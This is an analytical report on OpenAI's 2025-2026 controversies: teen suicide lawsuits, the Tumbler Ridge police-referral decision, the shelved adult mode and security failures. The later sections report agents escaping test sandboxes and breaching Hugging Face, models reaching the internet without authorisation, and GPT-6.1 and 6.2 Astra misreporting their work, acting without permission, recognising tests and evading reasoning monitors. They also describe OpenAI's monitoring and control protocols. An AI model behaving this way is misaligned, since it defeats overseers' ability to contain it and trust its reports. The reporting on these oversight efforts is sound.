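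OpenAI replied that testers had done much of this before the accounts finished linking, which can take several hours. If so, the tests are weak evidence about alerts on an established account, though a parent who has just switched alerts on could easily assume they work at once. The company's answer on crisis referrals is less convincing. It cited data that ChatGPT had displayed hotline information to under-18s more often during the period, but an increase in referrals is not a measure of how many it missed.

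Some of the dispute is about what the product should do. Common Sense counted it as a failure when a user kept saying they were 13 and ChatGPT did not switch to the teen version. OpenAI relies on several signals and may take up to two weeks to decide, which is a long time for a child in crisis to have weaker protections. Robbie Torney of Common Sense told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the teen version wasn't behaving very differently from the one before it.

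### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He began talking to it about suicide in March 2025, the same month as the strange emails, and killed himself in April, aged 16. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August.

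Their complaint alleges that the hurried launch of GPT-4o was to blame. It says OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Press accounts support only part of this, since according to Fortune, Mira Murati refused the extra time. The rushed tests concerned catastrophic risks, so another month of them would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o talks to a suicidal boy after several hours of conversation.

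In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also said that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. The history of suicidal thoughts is a serious argument about cause, but the referrals help OpenAI less because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

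The case is at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco court consolidated it with other suits. At least five of the 12 cases concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date. It may first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, since product liability law doesn't apply to services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), but a judge in the Character.AI case treated a chatbot as a product because the claims were about its design.

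### Foreseeable and foreseen

OpenAI's answer also called Adam's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable. In law, harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable company in the same position should have expected harm of that kind. A family suing for negligence needs to prove that the harm was foreseeable, but not that it was *foreseen*, meaning that someone at the company actually expected it.

Internal warnings help to prove that a harm was foreseeable, because a company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected something its own employee wrote down. They can also increase the damages a company owes if it loses. California allows punitive damages against a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety, and when the defendant is a corporation, the plaintiff must connect that state of mind to an officer, a director or a managing agent. A worried message in a chat channel may therefore do little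 to support punitive damages unless it reached someone senior. This gives companies a bad reason to keep warnings away from executives, though a company that does so can still lose because it should have known.

The strongest public evidence that anyone at OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm is Gretchen Krueger's work in 2020, during the dispute over Replika. She tested an older model, so her work doesn't show that anyone predicted what GPT-4o would do. But lawyers can ask for the memos and messages in which she and her colleagues argued about the danger. The March emails are weaker evidence. They alerted executives, a few weeks before Adam died, that the chatbot was affecting people strangely, but most of the senders were delighted.

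States as well as families are now suing OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate lawsuits that used the same lawyers and shared long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of their claims resemble those that other states had just settled with Meta.

### How OpenAI reviews a dangerous account

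In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let a lawsuit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside one brought for his mother. The ruling addressed whether both suits could proceed at the same time and did not decide whether the chatbot was to blame.

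OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for violent users. Classifiers and other software flag a conversation, then a trained reviewer reads it in context and dismisses it, bans the user or passes the case on for a deeper investigation. Investigators assess the risk against set criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reported in 2025 that OpenAI directed suicidal users to crisis lines and, to protect their privacy, did not refer them to the police.

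### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 this system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it. A spokeswoman later said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

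OpenAI banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the user, discussed the case, banned the user and didn't tell the police, but people disagree about who made the decision and why. Thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026 allege that the investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which also handles public relations, overruled it to protect the company's image. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI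 execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision or that investigators reported to him, and denied that public relations had played any role. The plaintiffs have not yet had to prove their claim, and Kwon's quoted statement doesn't identify who made the decision.

The lawsuits' account of the staff's finding and OpenAI's account of its threshold can both be true. The staff reportedly found the threat credible, but the rule also required it to be imminent. The attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who knew it would happen might not have been able to call it imminent in June. The rule suited a user about to leave the house with a gun, but not one who might spend months moving towards violence, when the police would have had the most time to act.

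The ban also stopped OpenAI from monitoring a user who worried its staff, without alerting anyone who could watch her instead. Dupré notes in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that the company's customer service had encouraged people with deactivated accounts to open new ones.

### The apology and the new protocol

Altman apologised to the town in a public letter for not reporting the account, and OpenAI has said it would now refer the same account to the police. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI still referred to imminent and credible risk but described the criteria as flexible, since a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon or a date. It also promised to look for a banned user's other accounts. The post did not mention Tumbler Ridge. Dupré reported that it appeared while journalists were asking OpenAI about seven lawsuits from victims' families, which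 became public the next day.

OpenAI now contacts the police far more often than it used to. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. It referred more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. At that pace, the yearly total would be more than 25 times the top of the earlier range. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but user growth could not plausibly explain such a large gap. OpenAI has not said how many of the referrals were justified. It plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

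OpenAI's relations with the victims have worsened. The September lawsuits brought the total to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued too, citing the rejected staff recommendation, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' and survivors' cases, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Nothing it told NPR's reporters suggests that it accepts legal liability, and it argued in court that British Columbia would be a better place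 to hear the original seven cases.

*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI argued it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. A therapist examines one patient at a time, whereas OpenAI cannot assess hundreds of millions of strangers. This difference is a good objection to a general duty to find dangerous users, but a weaker one in this case, because OpenAI's staff had already found the user and read what she wrote.

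### How high should the threshold be?

OpenAI's employees had argued in the summer of 2025 about the general rule for when to notify the police. Mint, citing the Journal, reports that staff from several departments met to review about ten cases. Investigators wanted to notify the police much more often. The legal team wanted to give users more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's views. The company has pointed out that an unannounced police visit can traumatise a young person and their family.

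OpenAI staff looked at one case the company had reported, in which a Tennessee high-school student seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. They also debated the case of a Texas teenager who came home from school and role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report him, and employees knew of no violence by him since. His messages sound at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, though the decision on Van Rootselaar is easy to condemn because of what followed. Reporting the Texas teenager might have brought armed officers to the home of a boy who was only fantasising.

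A hypothetical example shows how common such mistakes would be. Suppose that software flags a million users a year for violent talk and that 20 of them will attack someone. If reviewers recognised 90% of the attackers and misjudged only one in 1,000 of the others, they would refer 18 real cases and about 1,000 false ones to the police, so only about one referral in 57 would be right.

Even so, the referrals could be worth making. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a visit prevents one planned attack in four, the company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above one in 250. On these numbers, "credible and imminent" is much too strict. The threshold should be higher if police visits often go badly or rarely prevent attacks, and OpenAI would need to follow up its referrals to learn whether they do.

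Privacy is harder to include in such a calculation, because the harm falls on people whom nobody reports. A man with violent thoughts that horrify him may stop confiding in a chatbot, and perhaps in anyone, if he thinks the police will hear of it. This is a good reason to tell users exactly what leads to a referral, but a weaker reason not to report a conversation once several trained reviewers have read it and believe that someone may be killed, since the user has by then lost most of the privacy that the rule was protecting.

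OpenAI also has options between calling the police and doing nothing. In the Texas case, the product had already failed before any question of involving investigators arose, because ChatGPT played along for hours and advised the boy on where to enter the building. In late 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that it would no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons. Parents with linked accounts can also receive a notice if their child breaks the rules on violent threats. In a case like the one in Texas, a notice would involve an adult without sending police to the home, provided that the boy's parents had linked the accounts and the gun was not theirs.

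## ChatGPT's adult mode: advisers' objections and an indefinite delay

People objected to *adult mode*, a planned setting that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, before any user had it. In the Texas and Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's staff debated the accounts after ChatGPT had already talked to both users. OpenAI first promised adult mode for December 2025 and still had not released it a year later.

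### Altman's announcement

Sam Altman announced the plan in a post on X on 14 October 2025. ChatGPT had always refused erotic requests, under a ban that OpenAI's safety staff wrote in 2021. In the post, Altman claimed that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and promised to "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults". He also promised a chatbot that would "respond in a very human-like way", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*. Either change could deepen a lonely user's attachment to ChatGPT.

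Some OpenAI employees and executives had already suggested a range of pornographic products in 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Colleagues objected that the company was already struggling to keep users safe, especially their mental health, and the suggestions came to nothing. The Information recalled after the announcement that an interviewer had once asked Altman for a decision that was best for the world but not for winning, and he had answered, "We haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet."

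His post blindsided many staff and executives, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*. It came hours after OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts on wellbeing, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* notes. Like the GPT-4o launch party, the announcement committed the company to a date before its safety work was finished. This time, some of the people who would have to do that work apparently didn't know about the product.

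### What the council could and couldn't do

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the members' role is to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. None specialised in preventing suicide, according to ICT&Health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), which cites Ars Technica.

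Such advisers can help a company that has decided to build a product and wants to build it well. Before the council was formally created, some of its future members helped OpenAI choose which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. But the council has no power to delay or stop a product. When OpenAI introduced the members, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The company has not publicly committed to answering the council's objections in writing or to publishing them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model release, but there is no public sign that it considered adult mode, and a change to the content rules might not count as a model release.

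Council members had already expressed strong reservations when they met OpenAI's representatives in January 2026. The company told them it was going ahead. People familiar with the meeting told the Journal that the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access the sexual chats. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

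The Decoder describes this as a unanimous vote, but the Journal's report doesn't mention a formal vote, and a vote would not have been binding. The agreement is still striking, since experts often disagree about how ChatGPT should behave. But it doesn't show how many users adult mode would have hurt, because the members were predicting the effects of a product that nobody had tried. The "suicide coach" remark was one person's description of the worst case.

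The council began with eight members, including people from Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI now lists six on its page, none from either university, and doesn't explain the change there, which may be unrelated to adult mode.

### The risks on file and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's own staff had written down similar concerns. Documents seen by the Journal list compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drive towards more extreme or taboo content, and the crowding out of offline friendships and romances.

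The company's main answer was that adults should decide for themselves. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to the rules for R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). Some staff also worried that a ban on erotica relied on the kind of reasoning once used to suppress LGBT content. Their concern is fair, because a company that bans whatever makes it uncomfortable will probably ban some harmless things too.

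The film comparison is weaker because a chatbot, unlike a film, can adapt to what one person likes and continue every night. The council also objected more to dependence, which users don't choose, than to sexual content.

OpenAI planned to allow erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. This would have prevented "undressing" pictures like those Grok made, but it would probably have done little about dependence, since OpenAI's own trial had found no simple difference between text and voice.

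A spokeswoman said OpenAI also trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need real-world relationships. This at least addresses the right problem, but it is hard to combine with erotic role-play, because a user may ask the chatbot to play a jealous lover who wants him to herself.

OpenAI had a plan to monitor the long-term effects of adult mode, both good and bad, but it has not published the plan or said what result would make it withdraw the feature. Withdrawing it could also upset people, as OpenAI knew from the outcry when it removed GPT-4o. If a launch is that hard to reverse, monitoring is a poor substitute for evidence gathered before it.

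### How many teenagers could get in?

To keep minors out, OpenAI relied on *age prediction*, software that estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18. It introduced the software worldwide in January 2026, according to Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. The Journal's sources said that at one point it was classifying minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so

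$$0.12 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 12{,}000{,}000$$

minors could have passed the check. This calculation assumes that the 12% applies to all of ChatGPT's under-18 users and that the software hadn't improved by launch. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) later gave an error rate above 10%, without making clear whether that meant minors taken for adults or all mistakes. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have stood between a misclassified teenager and the erotica.

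Not all 12 million would have wanted adult mode, but if one in 20 had tried it, that would have been 600,000 teenagers a week. Many of them might have been 17, since older teenagers are presumably the hardest to tell from adults. But the error rate could have risen after launch, because teenagers who wanted to seem older could have opened new accounts and asked about things that mostly concern adults, such as mortgages.

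OpenAI could have let fewer minors in by being stricter about whom it treated as an adult. Software of this kind usually gives each account a score, and the company picks a cutoff. Raising the cutoff excludes more minors but also restricts more adults whose behaviour looks young. The table shows how this might work with 100 million minors and 700 million adults. It assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that 5% of adults are wrongly restricted at the first cutoff. The 5% is invented because OpenAI has not published the real figure.

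| Cutoff | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 12 million (12%) | 35 million (5%) |
| Stricter | 5 million (5%) | 84 million (12%) |
| Strictest | 1 million (1%) | About 218 million (31%) |

The first tightening restricts seven more adults for every minor it keeps out, and the second restricts about 33. Seven seems acceptable if the adults lose only erotica. Thirty-three is more doubtful, especially since the same software controls other protections, so adults would lose access to more than erotica. Some adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. Only better software would let fewer minors through while also restricting fewer adults.

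A second check, such as an identity document, would also help. Commercial age-verification systems are 92 to 97% accurate, according to research cited by The Next Web (2026). If such a system wrongly passed 3 to 8% of the 12 million, between 360,000 and 960,000 minors would get through both checks. The true number would probably be higher, because the two systems may well mistake the same teenagers for adults, and some teenagers could borrow a parent's account or documents. Adults would also have to give proof of identity to a company that stores their erotic conversations.

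The law left much of this decision to OpenAI. The Next Web reported that Britain's age-check rules exempt written erotica and that only seven US states had laws explicitly covering age checks for adult text.

Delaying adult mode didn't solve the whole problem, because a 14-year-old whom the software misclassified as an adult still got the adult version of ChatGPT, without the erotica.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

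Ryan Beiermeister led OpenAI's product policy team, which writes the rules for using the company's products. She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode and feared it would harm users, according to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed 'adult mode' fired for sexual discrimination*, a reprint of another Journal report. She also believed that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation content weren't effective enough and that the company couldn't adequately keep adult material from teenagers. The 12% error rate supports her concern about teenagers.

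OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". A spokeswoman said Beiermeister's departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, though it looks suspicious because OpenAI was then planning to launch adult mode within months. Several other employees had raised concerns about the feature, and the Journal didn't report that OpenAI fired any of them. Neither side has published evidence about the discrimination complaint, so outsiders can't judge it.

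The dismissal may have discouraged other critics even if OpenAI's account is true. Her colleagues knew that a senior opponent of the product had been fired, but most of them presumably couldn't see her personnel file.

### Why OpenAI put adult mode on hold

OpenAI missed its first target after Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT. It then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. The council's objections in January didn't stop the work. In February, Android Authority found evidence that OpenAI was developing a "Naughty chats" feature, as it recalled in *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026).

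In early March the company postponed the launch again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said it wanted to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as gains in intelligence and personality. Android Authority concluded from this statement that the team didn't seem to be running into obstacles. The Journal's sources later said that internal concerns and technical challenges had also contributed to the delay.

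Age prediction was one challenge, and another was permitting erotica while blocking scenes that involved children or a lack of consent. Whether a scene is allowed may depend on a character's age, mentioned 40 messages earlier. OpenAI also reportedly had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

Tangermann, citing the Journal, reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch adult mode in about a month. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) calls the feature "ultimately abandoned", but Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said only that it was "on hold".

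Adult mode was still on hold in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content and that the project had no launch date. OpenAI is not known to have launched, rescheduled or formally cancelled it by early December.

The advisers' objections alone did not make OpenAI shelve the feature, since it heard them in January and kept building. The technical problems are a good explanation for the missed deadline in March, but if OpenAI had only needed better software, it would more likely have set a later date than delayed the feature indefinitely.

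OpenAI's stated reason, that it had other priorities, is also plausible. According to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week, as part of a move towards business products and away from what it called "side quests". The reason is also convenient, because a company would rather cite other priorities than its own advisers' view that a product is dangerous.

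Investors seem to have been the main reason OpenAI delayed adult mode indefinitely. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* cites a Financial Times report that criticism from investors and resistance within the company were decisive. The Grok scandal had alarmed investors, Axios reported, and OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' suicides. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, according to Fortune, and Meta had suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and employees who had opposed the feature had a reason to emphasise their own role.

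On this evidence, technical problems probably caused the delay in early March, and investors' fears and the change of strategy then made it indefinite. The council's warnings contributed to the indefinite delay, since investors were worried about some of the same dangers. But the January meeting suggests that OpenAI would have launched adult mode over its advisers' objections once the software was good enough, if the product had been central to its business plan.

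In November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier that finds images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images than before while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The classifier may partly address Beiermeister's concern about child exploitation, but it would do little to police adult mode, which was to be text only. The lawsuits that eight states filed in October have made a launch riskier for the company.

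After shelving the feature, OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Researchers could start without adult mode by following people who already use erotic chatbots elsewhere and comparing them with similar people who don't. OpenAI has not said what findings would lead it to launch adult mode or drop it for good.

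## Security warnings and withheld models at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI shelved adult mode in March 2026 for several reasons it never fully explained. Six months later, it withheld the next version of its most capable model, citing safety. Between the two decisions, its models broke into another company's systems. Employees had warned months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests.

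### The emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about how the company monitored its newest models while staff tested what the models could do, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman that DT Next also carried. The article reports that the executives said the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

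The reporters saw the messages, so the warning is well documented. The claim that nothing changed rests on the two employees, who spoke anonymously, and the article doesn't identify the executives who replied. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't show that either man wrote the reply. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

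The executives reportedly argued for speed by citing the release date, not anything the tests might reveal. They could have made a decent case that delaying tests also delays finding out what the models can do. But monitoring matters most during such tests, because they may use models with weakened safeguards.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but he conceded "a need to move faster" on security. In his quoted remarks, he didn't deny the emails or the answer about release dates. The reporting channels are a weak defense, since the two employees had already reached top executives.

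Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, relaying NDTV, reports that staff warned management and the board about weak internal security even before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. They feared that too many employees could see too much of the company's code. OpenAI said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted storage. In August 2026, after the break-in, a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work, though that figure comes from a single source.

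### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them with reduced safeguards as *agents*, which use software tools to complete long tasks with little supervision. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

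According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI considers this the most severe incident of its kind so far and said the models reached limited private data. The company blamed this and other incidents on insufficient security controls and on models that had advanced faster than it expected. That explanation supports the employees' general complaint, but it doesn't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the breach, since someone would also have had to notice the alert and stop the agents in time.

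One of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reported that, a day before announcing the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use over safety concerns. That model had published test results online after OpenAI told it to keep them private. Adler compared the breach to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight, when a review just before release would have come too late to protect them.

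### Pausing the training

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It later let some of that work resume under tighter limits. In August it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Besides the breach, OpenAI cited early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

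OpenAI also now uses software to check the activity of its most advanced models as they work. The software passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If an alert indicates that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is close to the standard Brundage thought OpenAI had abandoned. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

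These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a model in training got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described training in mid-November as having "only recently" resumed, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-day halt unless OpenAI restarted training in stages. A review of past activity then found other cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone unnoticed. The employees who had complained about monitoring therefore seem to have been right that it was weak, whatever part that played in the July breach.

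### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of *alignment*, meaning how well a model does what people want.

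According to the Journal's report, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said the model was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

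In a similar episode in April 2025, OpenAI launched a model that did well on some measures but worried the people who tested it. This time the concern came with test scores and a comparison with the previous model, which made it easier to act on than a feeling that something was slightly off. After the 2025 update, which flattered users, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and here it apparently did.

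OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. But the decision also had a commercial downside, since Anthropic released a new model the same day and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, since a business won't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work. The safety staff's objection was therefore also a commercial one, which is much less often true of a warning about emotional dependence.

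OpenAI hoped to put the withheld model's base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unclear from the launch coverage whether Astra came from the same base model.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, an agent might fail to open one of ten files and deliver its analysis without mentioning the gap. This is close to the dishonesty for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but there are no public scores for GPT-6.1 to compare it with.

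GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. Both findings make a good alignment score less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. Thezvi argues that if tests become easier for models to recognise, a model that only matches its predecessor's score has become less aligned.

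### Three stages and a safety case

The day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI described its new safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

1. In **research**, staff train and test the model in isolation, with no live internet access. They rely mostly on containment and monitoring because they don't yet know how the model will behave. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out, to find weaknesses in the barriers.
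2. In **internal deployment**, employees use the model for practical work. It may gain access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code, so its own behaviour matters more.
3. In **external deployment**, the public or selected customers get the model.

The first two reviews are the main change because the Hugging Face breach happened before any release decision. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家.

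OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. This wording allows a review but doesn't require one. The company also doesn't name the person who decides whether a model can move from research to internal use. The new description doesn't clearly change the existing rule that the SAG advises and management decides.

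OpenAI also wants *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that no advanced reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI's current documents may fall well short of them.

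A simple safety case might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The argument would list the barriers in its way, and the evidence would include attempts to get past them. If testers made 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeded, a standard rule of thumb would let them be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. But if the training run gave the model a million similar opportunities, it could still escape up to 1,000 times. The next model may also be better at escaping than the one the testers used. A good safety case would therefore also need to show that staff could detect and contain an escape.

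Since September, anyone at OpenAI has also been able to flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. The company aims to disclose simple cases publicly within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Shane Jones had wanted something like this at Microsoft, where nobody told him when to expect a reply. But the process covers things a model has already done. The two employees who wrote about poor monitoring had no incident to report, so their emails might not have qualified.

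### What outsiders can verify

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

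Apollo's assignment shows how outsiders could test a safety case. Its team of six has four months to assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

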